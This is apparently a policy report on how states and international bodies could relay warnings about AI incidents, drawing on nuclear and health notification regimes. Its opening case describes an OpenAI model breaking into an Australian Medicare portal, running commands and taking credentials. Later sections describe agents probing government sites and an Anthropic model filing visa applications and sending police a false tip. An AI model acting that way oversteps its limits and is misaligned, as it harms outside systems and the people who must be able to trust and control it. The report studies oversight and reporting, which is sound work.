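A deadline helps only if the warning goes to an office that will read it and pass it on. In September 2026 OpenAI told an Australian agency that one of its models had got into a government website, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national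 health insurance system. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the model ran commands there, took internal files and login credentials, and left its own files behind.

OpenAI did not notice at the time. It found the activity when it reviewed old training runs after the Hugging Face breach, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They read the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to test the claim on Monday. OpenAI had not written to the security operations center, which works around the clock and whose analysts joined in on Monday night.

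The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the same day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog's summary of press reports, adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Earlier that month, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

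OpenAI's models had also accessed systems at three other Australian agencies. The company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. It said the last case fell below its thresholds for disclosure, which it did not publish. A single national contact could have received all four reports and seen that they belonged to one pattern.

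The email's wording also made the incident easy to underestimate. OpenAI described it as a "security vulnerability" and wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI said the model had taken some credentials.

It is unclear whether the US government knew about the breach before Australia did. The public accounts do not mention any report to the US government, and until October the White House had not told developers to disclose incidents immediately.

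The known damage was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, and OpenAI says that its models took no individual patient records. The model may not even have had to break in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's code had directed visitors to an access point that required no login. That analysis came out before OpenAI said that its model had run commands and retrieved credentials, so it may explain only part of what happened. Either way, Australia needed to know that its website was badly secured.

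### Which duty would have helped

The delay had three parts, and a different duty would have shortened each.

| Stage | Length | Duty that could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it | Up to 54 days | Developers must monitor their agents during training and tests |
| From the discovery to the email | At least 29 days | Developers must report within a fixed time |
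| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | States must run a focal point |

A treaty that obliged the United States to warn Australia would not have helped on its own if US officials did not know about the breach. If the company had also been required to tell the US government within 24 hours, and the government to warn Australia within another 48, the warning would have arrived by about 15 August, nearly four weeks before the email. The case would have met the sample trigger clause because it was unusual and an AI agent had run commands on another country's government server.

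Even that warning would have come eight weeks after the breach. The longest stage was the time before anyone noticed it, which no notification duty can shorten. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would now notify affected parties immediately, add monitoring during training and review its agents' tests going back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting and concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

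Australia now plans to make AI companies report incidents to it directly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government intends to introduce the law in 2027. Such a law does not depend on Washington's cooperation, and it works well when the company knows whom its model has harmed, but less well when the company does not know which countries are at risk. A developer would also struggle to follow a hundred national reporting laws during an emergency. Under a treaty, it could send one report to its own government, which would pass it on to the others.

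### The nuclear route

A nuclear warning starts with the plant's operator. In the United States, an operator that declares an emergency must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. The national authority then decides whether the accident meets the convention's criteria for notification.

Article 7 of the Early Notification Convention requires each state to tell the IAEA and the other parties which authorities and which point of contact will send and receive notices. These contacts and the IAEA's own must be available at all times. In practice, states name a warning point, which must answer at any hour, and a competent authority, which can send official information and answer questions. The same office can serve as both.

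National officials normally notify the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies, with telephone, email and fax as backups. The center checks that the message is genuine and alerts the other contact points. Under Article 4, the IAEA must inform its members, the parties to the convention and any other state that the accident may physically affect.

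The center also runs exercises to check whether the contact points respond. A test message to the Services Australia inbox would probably have exposed the problem within two days.

But if the operator hides the accident or the national authority decides that it does not qualify, the IAEA has nothing to pass on. The IAEA can ask a government about a news report, but the convention does not oblige the government to answer. Only an affected state has a right to a prompt reply, and it may not know that it is affected.

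### The health route

The health regulations provide a way around a government that does not report. Each state has a national focal point that WHO can reach at all times, and WHO has its own contact points in its regional offices. The focal point sends notifications to WHO and collects information from the rest of the government, including hospitals, laboratories and border officials.

Under Article 9, WHO may also use reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors or another government. Before acting on these reports, it must assess them and then try to verify them with the state where the event is supposedly happening. WHO must normally tell states where a report came from, but it can keep the source confidential when it has good reason. This can protect a doctor in a country that punishes people for revealing an outbreak.

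When WHO sends a verification request under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to send a first reply or acknowledge the request, and to send the information it has about the event. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the state turns the offer down, WHO may still share what it knows with other states when the risk is serious enough, so refusing to cooperate does not guarantee secrecy.

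Article 11 limits what WHO may pass on. WHO must send states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. But it generally may not make a state's notification available to other states unless one of several conditions applies, such as when WHO has declared an international emergency, when it has confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, or when control measures are unlikely to work. It must consult the affected state first. It may inform the public if news of the event is already out and people need a reliable account.

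These limits make a government more willing to report early, because WHO will not immediately announce the outbreak to its trading partners, but other countries may have to wait for information they could use. Rules for AI incidents should favor sharing more strongly, because an AI agent can reach a new country in seconds. A suitable default for most incidents would be to send every notice to all focal points in confidence and make the public announcement later.

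A version of Articles 9 and 10 for AI would have been useful in the summer of 2026. When Hugging Face disclosed that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it, an international body could have asked the United States and China whether a company on their territory was responsible. Outsiders can also detect agents. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said that swarms of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. WHO could act on a report like this if it concerned a disease.

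### Who would receive a report in the United States, Europe and China

In October 2026, the United States began to set up a process for developers to flag incidents. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing it. Hoefer reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices the day after that decision.

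The guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the controls its operator has set. This definition is much wider than California's because it applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It excludes events in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving. The guidance also covers near misses and provides channels for sharing information with the three agencies.

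This could give the US government most of what it would need to notify other governments. But a process for companies to report to federal officials does not oblige those officials to tell anyone abroad. The Department of War's role could also make sharing harder, since officials may classify what they receive. CISA would be a more natural focal point because it is a civilian agency used to exchanging warnings with foreign counterparts.

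Voluntary reporting can extend to incidents that no law requires a company to look for. Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted visa applications, and it also reported other unintended actions by its models. Reporting the applications was easier because the affected government was Anthropic's own. If the model had found another country's visa form, the company would have had to work out which foreign office to contact, as OpenAI had to in Australia.

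In July, in another of Anthropic's cases, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and they complained about the wait. At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would have reported a breach like OpenAI's "within a matter of days or sooner". The Philadelphia case is roughly consistent with that claim, but the police had the false tip for more than two months. A company's promise to report quickly is much more useful if it also searches its records quickly.

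In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems report to a national authority in the country where the incident happened, and that authority must immediately inform the Commission. The Commission can therefore see incidents across all 27 member states, but the AI Act does not require it to warn governments outside the EU. An AI treaty could follow the nuclear convention, whose parties include both the member states and Euratom, the EU's nuclear community.

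Under Chinese cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a significant incident. Most other network operators have four hours to inform the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Chinese government could therefore learn of an AI-driven cyberattack long before California's 15-day deadline. But these rules concern harm to networks and data, so they would not necessarily cover a model that helped someone design a weapon. The Cyberspace Administration would be an obvious focal point.

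### Models that nobody operates centrally

A company that runs its own model can search its logs and shut the model down. If it has published the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the company can't see what they do with it. The person running the copy may be the attacker, and a duty that begins with "the operator shall report" would then rely on the attacker to report the incident.

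Other people will usually have to report the incident. The victim sees the attack, the cloud provider may see unusual activity on its servers, and the operators of a site that distributes the weights know which versions people are downloading. Security researchers may recognize the model from its behavior. Each has only part of the evidence, so a focal point needs to accept reports from all of them and should not require proof of which model was involved.

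The duty to notify should fall on whichever state first has reason to believe that a reportable incident has happened. This may be the country of the victim, the computers or the developer. If a modified Chinese model attacked Kenyan banks from servers in Germany, Kenya would probably know first. It could warn the other parties and ask Germany to find the servers. China would mainly contribute technical help, because the developer may know how to recognize the model or which safeguards an attacker has removed.

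A notice about an open-weight model may have to stay active for years, since nobody can recall the copies. It is closer to a warning about a flaw in old software than to a report of an accident at a plant. Other countries would need to know how to defend themselves against the model, and hearing that its developer had fixed the problem would not help them much.

### Notices that contain secrets

Software companies and security researchers who find a dangerous flaw in a product routinely tell the maker privately, and usually publish the details only after the maker has had time to fix it, often 90 days. A notice about an AI incident cannot wait that long if an AI agent is already exploiting the flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers a compromise. Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, but in exceptional cases the national team that receives the report can delay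 passing it to other countries' teams.

The recipients are a harder problem, because a state may fear that its warning will give a rival a flaw to exploit. Several governments keep software flaws secret to use for spying, and the national office that defends computers may belong to an intelligence agency, as it does in Australia. Chinese rules from 2021 address the same fear by barring people who discover unpublished flaws from giving them to foreign organizations, except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who traced an AI attack to a flaw in widely used software could therefore report the flaw to the software's maker but not to a foreign government.

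This is a further reason to give the technical details only to those who can repair the flaw. Other governments would still learn at once which product to protect and how, for example by disconnecting it. Skilled attackers can sometimes find a flaw from that information alone, so the notice would still carry some risk. But sending no notice would usually be worse when an AI system is already exploiting the flaw in several countries.

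Trade secrets should be easier to protect, because a foreign government needs to know what the system did and how to recognize it, but rarely how the company trained it. The company may worry more about its own legal position. As Hoefer points out, a candid report of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed helps both safety researchers and anyone suing the company.

The review that Australia commissioned after the Medicare breach recommended looking at protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says these would be modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. The same review also suggested criminal penalties for egregious violations. The law could include both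 if it protected the contents of a prompt report and still allowed penalties for failing to send one.

EU law already allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information about AI with regulators in other countries if an agreement with those regulators guarantees adequate confidentiality. Few countries could negotiate such agreements one by one, so a treaty on AI incidents should include its own confidentiality rules. A company should be able to ask its government to withhold particular details, but not the notice itself.

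### Choosing who passes the warning on

The quickest option is to use the national computer emergency response teams, which already help organizations deal with hacking. Many of them belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, and routinely exchange technical warnings. Such a team would have understood OpenAI's email at once, because the email described a weakness in a server. The team would be less able to judge a report that a model had given someone expert help with a pathogen, and would need to bring in other specialists.

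The United Nations has kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents since 2024, and more than a hundred states have joined. Governments can use the directory to find the right contact, but it doesn't oblige them to call. States could add AI contacts to it without negotiating a treaty.

The AI safety institutes have the most relevant expertise, but their international network, which nine countries and the European Commission launched in 2024, does not include China. The institutes mainly do research and testing, so most would need new staff to answer messages at night. Australia's institute was among the bodies that heard about the Medicare breach nine days after the email. It would be good at advising a focal point but poorly suited to serving as one.

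Direct contact between governments is fast and discreet, and the channel between the United States and China will depend on it. But an incident that affects many countries would require dozens of separate messages, and a government in a hurry might inform only its allies. The nuclear convention avoids this problem by letting a state warn its neighbors directly while the IAEA informs everyone else.

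Only an international body could collect unofficial reports and demand an answer from the government concerned, as WHO does under Articles 9 and 10 of the International Health Regulations. A rival government could also ask, but it would be less likely to get an honest answer. Creating such a body for AI would take years. The drafters of the nuclear and health rules could rely on the IAEA and WHO, which had existed for decades and already had staff, budgets and members.

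Governments could start by naming their emergency response teams as focal points for AI incidents, giving developers their contact details and testing them with unannounced messages. A company would send the same first report to its own government's focal point and to the focal point of any other country it knew its system had harmed. The company's government would then warn the other countries. An existing international organization could later host a small office to relay notices and send verification requests. This would be easier to agree on than a new agency with its own powers.

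## How well states have kept the nuclear duty

Article 2 of the Early Notification Convention contains the duty to warn, but no state is known to have given formal notice of an accident under it. The IAEA does not publish all communications between its contact points, so the public could have missed a notice of a minor accident. But Japan did not use Article 2 even for the Fukushima accident of 2011, the only accident since Chernobyl at Level 7 on the INES scale. States have instead reported voluntarily, and in two cases somebody kept quiet.

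### What states report without a duty

In 2024 the IAEA learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities, according to its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). The total includes events that the agency picked up from earthquake alerts and the news, so it is not a count of government reports.

States also contribute to several databases. One records 4,626 incidents of theft, loss and smuggling of radioactive material from 1993 to 2025, or about 140 a year (Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026)). Another collects lessons from mishaps at plants that make or process nuclear fuel, and the participating countries have more than 92% of such plants.

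Voluntary reports can be slow. A British worker inhaled radioactive material in October 2025, but the country's regulator did not post the event on the IAEA's public list until July 2026. Routine monitoring revealed the dose only after the event, and the delay did no harm because nobody abroad was in danger. Such lists mainly help others learn from mistakes.

Most nuclear events fall far short of the convention's threshold for notification. In 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction. Two of them died, but the accident posed no danger to other countries.

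It is less clear whether the convention covered an accident in Spain in May 1998, when a steelworks near Algeciras melted a radioactive cesium source that had ended up in scrap metal. The company told the Spanish regulator about ten days later, and monitoring stations as far away as Germany detected the cesium. The convention covers radioisotopes used in industry, but it is doubtful whether that includes a lost source in a furnace, and the doses abroad were trivial.

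### Fukushima

The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident struck at 05:46 Coordinated Universal Time on 11 March 2011. According to the IAEA's timed account (2011), the agency's emergency center learned of the earthquake 56 minutes later from the agency's own seismic safety center. The emergency center made contact with Japan's nuclear regulator at 07:21, and at 08:06 it posted the regulator's first message on a secure website for all contact points.

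That was two hours and twenty minutes after the earthquake and about two hours before the Japanese government declared a nuclear emergency. In 1986, the Soviet Union had taken almost three days to say anything about Chernobyl.

However, according to the IAEA, Japan provided its information under Article 3, the voluntary route. This is hard to reconcile with the convention, because Article 1 requires only the possibility of a release that would endanger another country. Nobody could rule that out in the first days, when reactor cores were melting and buildings were exploding. Japan could reply that the doses abroad turned out to be very low.

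The choice of article matters legally because, under Article 6 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, affected states have a right to prompt answers only from a state that has given notice under Article 2. The choice made little difference in practice, because the IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not a government invokes the convention, and it sent out status reports twice a day. But an AI agreement that offers both a mandatory and a voluntary notice, as the sample trigger clause does, should attach the same follow-up duties to both, or governments will probably prefer the voluntary one.

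The quality of Japan's information was a bigger problem than its speed. Six days after the earthquake, the IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo to press for more openness and for timely official data. Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised to improve matters, and the agency stationed liaison officers in the city. Confusion probably caused some of the trouble. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* notes that Japan's emergency plans did not cover a nuclear accident and a natural disaster happening at the same time.

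Japan's neighbors complained most about the water released from the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In April 2011 the plant's operator pumped about 10,000 metric tons of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for water that was far more contaminated. South Korea objected that nobody had told it beforehand.

The dispute returned in April 2021, when Japan decided to release treated water from the plant over about 30 years. At an IAEA conference, South Korean vice minister Yong Hong-taek criticized Japan for deciding "without sufficient consultation" with its closest neighbor (Asia Business Daily's *Government Urges IAEA to Reconsider Japan's Decision to Release Contaminated Water*). The operator dilutes the water to one-fortieth of the concentration that Japanese standards allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The convention covers accidents, not planned releases, so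 South Korea could not invoke it. The IAEA made a separate arrangement to share its monitoring data with South Korea, and Korean experts have visited the agency's office at the plant.

After the accident, the IAEA's members adopted an action plan on nuclear safety in September 2011. The plan expanded the agency's role in emergencies to include analyzing the available information and publishing likely scenarios. Previously, the agency had mostly relayed what the government concerned had sent. The plan also called for states to consider proposals to amend the 1986 Early Notification Convention, but they have not changed it.

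Reporting did get faster. Just over an hour after a strong earthquake hit Japan on 1 January 2024, the IAEA's duty manager received a message about six nuclear plants that might have been affected, according to an article republished by Energy Jobline (2026). The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since inspectors found no abnormalities and Japan had nothing awkward to report.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

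In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe began to find ruthenium-106 in their air filters. This radioactive metal forms in reactor fuel, and the laboratories do not normally detect it. The IAEA asked governments in the region to share their measurements and report any event that might explain them, but no government reported such an event.

Scientists had to work out the origin themselves. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson and colleagues, 2019) combined measurements from most of Europe. The ruthenium cloud's arrival time at each station, together with wind data, pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the large Mayak complex reprocesses spent nuclear fuel.

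The contents of the filters fit that location. A reactor accident would have released a mixture that included iodine and cesium, but the filters held almost nothing except ruthenium, which suggests the release came from a plant that separates spent fuel into its chemical elements. The researchers also compared ruthenium-106 with ruthenium-103, which decays much faster, and calculated that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier. Plants usually wait longer before reprocessing fuel, but Mayak had an order for a strong cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy, which required unusually fresh fuel.

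Hopp and colleagues (2020) later measured the stable ruthenium isotopes in the filters and found that they matched spent fuel from a common type of Russian civilian reactor, not the production of plutonium for weapons.

In November 2017, Russia's own weather service reported high levels of ruthenium near Mayak. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied any accident there, and a Russian commission suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere. The evidence that Mayak was the source is circumstantial, but it comes from several independent methods, and nobody has offered another explanation that fits as well.

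Whether Russia broke the convention is less clear. Article 1 lists reprocessing plants, and the release crossed borders. But the levels in the rest of Europe were harmless, and a lawyer could argue that they had no "radiological safety significance". Russia never made this argument, which would have meant admitting to an accident and calling it too small to report. It denied that there had been an accident, which looks much more like avoidance. Mayak's managers may have hidden the release from Moscow, in which case the failure began inside the country, as with SARS in Guangdong.

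### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. The defense ministry at first said radiation levels were normal. The weather service later reported that levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk had briefly risen to as much as 16 times the usual level.

Rosatom said its staff had been testing a rocket engine with an isotope power source. American officials concluded that a crew had been recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea when its reactor exploded. The weather service found short-lived isotopes of barium and strontium in its samples. These support the American account because a reactor produces them and a simple isotope battery does not.

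Whether the convention applied depends on which account is true. It would cover a reactor in a missile, just as it covers one on a submarine, but probably not an isotope power source in a rocket engine, because it lists such power sources only for spacecraft. Either way, Russia could have said that the release posed no danger abroad. Norway measured traces of radioactive iodine near the border in the following days but could not establish where they came from.

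The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reads the Soviet Union's earlier promise to report nuclear accidents voluntarily as also covering military facilities. Russia is not known to have sent any notice under that promise.

Russia hosts monitoring stations for the organization preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty. Two days after the explosion, the stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data on airborne radioactivity, and two more stopped on 13 August. The organization's head, Lassina Zerbo, made the outage public. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary, which was correct, because the treaty has never entered into force. At least two stations later resumed and sent the missing data. Technical faults remain possible, but four unrelated faults in one week would be unlikely.

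### Nuclear plants in wartime

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine routinely accuse each other of endangering the plant (Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026)).

On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. It was the 28th time in the war that the plant had to rely on diesel generators, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling. On 26 November the IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days and was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so engineers could repair the line.

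None of these power losses has released radioactive material, so they are near misses, which the convention does not cover. If a release became likely, it is unclear which state would have to warn other governments. The convention bases the duty on either jurisdiction or control. Ukraine has legal jurisdiction over the plant and Russia has physical control, so other governments could receive two contradictory notices, or none.

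Since 2022, the IAEA has gotten around this problem by stationing its own experts at Ukraine's nuclear plants to report what they see. The update that described the power loss also mentioned 91 drone alerts at the Chernobyl site, some for drones within 100 meters of a spent fuel store. When a Russian drone hit the steel arch over the ruined Chernobyl reactor in February 2025, an IAEA team there heard the explosion, and the agency announced it the same day. The convention gives the IAEA no right to post staff anywhere, so this arrangement depends on the consent of whoever controls each site.

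In Iran, the IAEA had to rely on the ordinary channel, the national nuclear regulator. On 2 March 2026, during military strikes on the country, the agency told its board that its emergency center had tried to contact the regulator and received no response (IAEA, 2026). The agency could say only that radiation levels in neighboring countries were normal. The regulator may have had orders not to answer, or it may have lost its phone lines.

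### Why there are no formal notices

A small number of notifications could mean that few accidents have met the threshold for reporting, that the threshold is too vague to bind anyone, or that states avoid their duty. Different cases support different explanations.

| Event | Did the duty to notify apply? | How other countries learned of it | Best explanation for the lack of a formal notice |
|---|---|---|---|
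| Algeciras, 1998 | Doubtful | Monitoring stations and Spanish authorities | Outside or at the edge of the convention's scope |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | No | Japanese announcements | No danger abroad |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Probably | Japan's voluntary messages through the IAEA | Vague threshold |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | Unclear, since levels abroad were harmless | Monitoring stations | Avoidance |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Unclear, since it depends on the device and the danger abroad | Russian statements, news reports and foreign officials | Avoidance, made easier by the vague threshold |
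| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Not so far | IAEA staff and both governments | No release |

Serious accidents are rare, which explains most of the record. In the forty years since Chernobyl, only Fukushima has come close to it in scale, and most of the events the IAEA learns of each year could not hurt anyone in another country.

The vague threshold explains why Japan gave no formal notice even after Fukushima. Japan shared information about the accident within hours, but it could treat its messages as voluntary because nothing in the convention forced it to concede that the accident was dangerous to other states.

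Only two cases involved avoidance, but a duty to warn would have mattered most in those two because the government had something to hide. Clearer wording would have removed one excuse, but it probably would not have led a government to warn others if it denied the event or was protecting a secret weapon.

The scarcity of nuclear accidents also limits what the drafters of an AI agreement can learn from the nuclear record. The duty to report has almost never applied, so it has rarely been inconvenient. AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems in 2026 alone, so governments would have to decide far more often whether to report an AI incident. Each time, they could evade the duty or become more used to complying with it.

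### What the convention built

The number of formal notices understates what the convention has achieved. It required every party to name a contact point, and the IAEA has since added an operations manual, a secure website and regular exercises. Defenders of the convention can also argue that it created an expectation of openness, so a government that stays silent now has to explain why.

The convention did not provide for its parties to meet, and their contact points did not do so until June 2001, on the IAEA's initiative. At the next meeting, delegates from 55 states were still discussing duplicate faxes, confusion over time zones and the need for a standard for how quickly notices should arrive (IAEA, *Report of the Second Meeting*, 2003). Large exercises now simulate a severe accident every few years. The IAEA planned to add cybersecurity and closer cooperation with Bulgaria and Moldova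 to the June 2025 exercise in Romania.

Fukushima is good evidence in favor of the nuclear notification system. The IAEA knew whom to call in Japan, had a website for posting what it learned, and could put more than 200 trained staff on shifts. Japan might have told the world even without a duty to do so, since it is a democracy with a free press and the explosions were on television. But without the IAEA's system, other governments would have had to piece the information together from news reports and their embassies.

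In the ruthenium case, the same network helped collect measurements that were used to trace the cloud, but it could not get any state to admit to the release. After Nyonoksa, the network produced nothing useful, and monitoring stations stopped running despite the expectation of openness. In the wars in Ukraine and Iran, the agency learned far more where it had its own staff present than where it relied on a contact point to answer.

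The contact points also need constant attention. According to the IAEA, only 42% confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51% the year before. Some of the others may have read the message without replying, but the agency cannot tell, and in a real emergency it would have to telephone them. An AI agreement should therefore require its first meeting and first unannounced test within a year of taking effect, and a published list of the focal points that answered.

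## How well states have kept the health duty

Disease outbreaks are far more common than nuclear accidents, so states have had to apply the health duty much more often. Governments in WHO's African region alone report more than a hundred major health events a year. Most of these reports are routine, and researchers have measured how long they take. The few outbreaks that became international emergencies show how governments act when a report may harm their interests.

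### How long outbreaks take to come to light

WHO publishes short notices about outbreaks under the title Disease Outbreak News. Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, used the notices from 1996 to 2009 to estimate how long each outbreak had lasted before anyone recognized it and before the public heard of it. Both delays got shorter, with discovery improving by 7.3% a year and public reporting by 6.2%, although the gain in discovery was statistically clear in only one region, the Western Pacific.

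*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added five more years of data, for a total of 347 outbreaks. It left out single cases, foodborne outbreaks, laboratory accidents and diseases that are always present or return every season. The median outbreak was discovered after 20 days, reported to the public after 32 and announced by WHO after 49. Over the longer period, discovery improved by 5.5% a year and public reporting by only 2.5%, so progress had slowed.

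The researchers also compared outbreaks before and after 15 June 2007, when the revised IHR took effect. After that date, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day. This shortens a typical delay by a little under half, not by 84% as Kluberg and colleagues state. Before 2007, two or three outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and afterwards none did. The time to public reporting did not clearly change.

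The study does not show that the regulations caused the faster discovery. The researchers repeated the comparison using June of other years as the dividing line and found the largest difference at 2005, two years before the rules took effect. SARS had already pushed governments to improve their surveillance, and the internet was making local news easier to find. Some states may also have started preparing when they adopted the rules in May 2005. Almost every country joined at once, so there is no comparison group for separating these causes.

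The data also leave out any outbreak that a government successfully hid, because WHO never published a notice about it. But Kluberg and colleagues grouped the outbreaks by how democratic the country was at the time, and those figures may reflect some concealment.

| Countries | Median days to discovery | Median days to public report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most democratic | 17 | 23 | 6 |
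| Fairly democratic | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| Less democratic | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Least democratic | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks fastest, but the public then waited longest to hear about them. This pattern is consistent with some governments keeping quiet about outbreaks they knew of. But the evidence is weak, because the groups of countries also differ in their regions and diseases, and the researchers did not think the results by political system showed a clear trend.

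*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) reports how long governments took to notify WHO of known outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, which the other two studies did not measure. Over those three years, the median time from the first case to detection by national authorities fell from 14 days to 4, but the median time from detection to notifying WHO rose from 1 day to 4. At least half of the 2019 notices therefore took longer than the 72 hours that the IHR allow for assessment and notification together.

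That does not necessarily mean states broke the duty. Cholera and measles were the most common diseases in the sample, and many of those outbreaks may not have met the threshold for international notification. Officials who detect an outbreak earlier also know less about it, so they may need more time before they report. Key dates were missing for more than a third of the outbreaks, so the researchers, most of whom worked for WHO's African office, had to leave those outbreaks out when they measured detection.

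Newer studies have looked mainly at reporting within countries. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the early response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* applied it to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. For hemorrhagic fevers, detection took a median of six days and notification a median of less than one day. For diseases that vaccines can prevent, detection took a median of 16 days, and 157 days in one case.

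Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, asked African governments about their outbreaks in 2024. The first patient took a median of four days to reach a health facility, and only 40% of the 83 outbreaks met the three-day target. About three quarters of the reports then moved up the system within a day. In most of these studies, finding the outbreak took longer than reporting it.

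An AI agreement could make reporting delays much easier to measure by requiring every notice to state when the incident began, when anyone first noticed it and when a public authority first heard of it. Otherwise, researchers will again have to reconstruct the dates from news reports and won't be able to tell whether the duty made a difference.

### Influenza in Mexico

On 12 April 2009 Mexico told WHO's regional office about an outbreak of respiratory illness in La Gloria, a small town in Veracruz. Nobody yet knew that a new influenza virus was circulating. American laboratories identified the virus in two children in California, and the United States reported the cases to WHO on 18 April. Mexico had sent samples to Canada, where a laboratory found the same virus on 23 April. Two days later WHO declared the first international health emergency under the revised rules.

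Mexico and the United States both met their duty to report the 2009 H1N1 flu outbreak to WHO. People in La Gloria, Mexico, had been falling ill since March, so most of the delay came before anyone understood what was happening. WHO warned all countries within 13 days of Mexico's first report.

Mexico's openness led several countries to suspend flights and others to ban Mexican pork, although influenza does not spread through eating pork. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that critics accused WHO of causing unnecessary fear and that several member states ignored its recommendations. The pandemic was also milder than many experts had feared. This may have made WHO more cautious when Ebola appeared in West Africa five years later.

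### Ebola in West Africa

The first known patient in the Ebola epidemic, a small boy in a village in southeastern Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. Ebola had never caused an outbreak in West Africa, and local doctors did not recognize it. Hospitals alerted the health ministry to an unidentified and deadly disease on 10 March 2014. A laboratory in France identified the virus later that month, and WHO announced on 23 March that Guinea had notified it of the outbreak.

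So the disease spread for at least ten weeks before the government knew of it, and no duty to notify could have shortened that delay. Kluberg and colleagues note that the disease had time to reach Conakry, the capital, before control measures began.

Guinea then took almost two weeks to tell WHO, apparently because it was waiting for a diagnosis. The rules did not require a diagnosis, since a cluster of unexplained deaths is both serious and unexpected. Guinea could have notified WHO within three days of the hospitals' alert.

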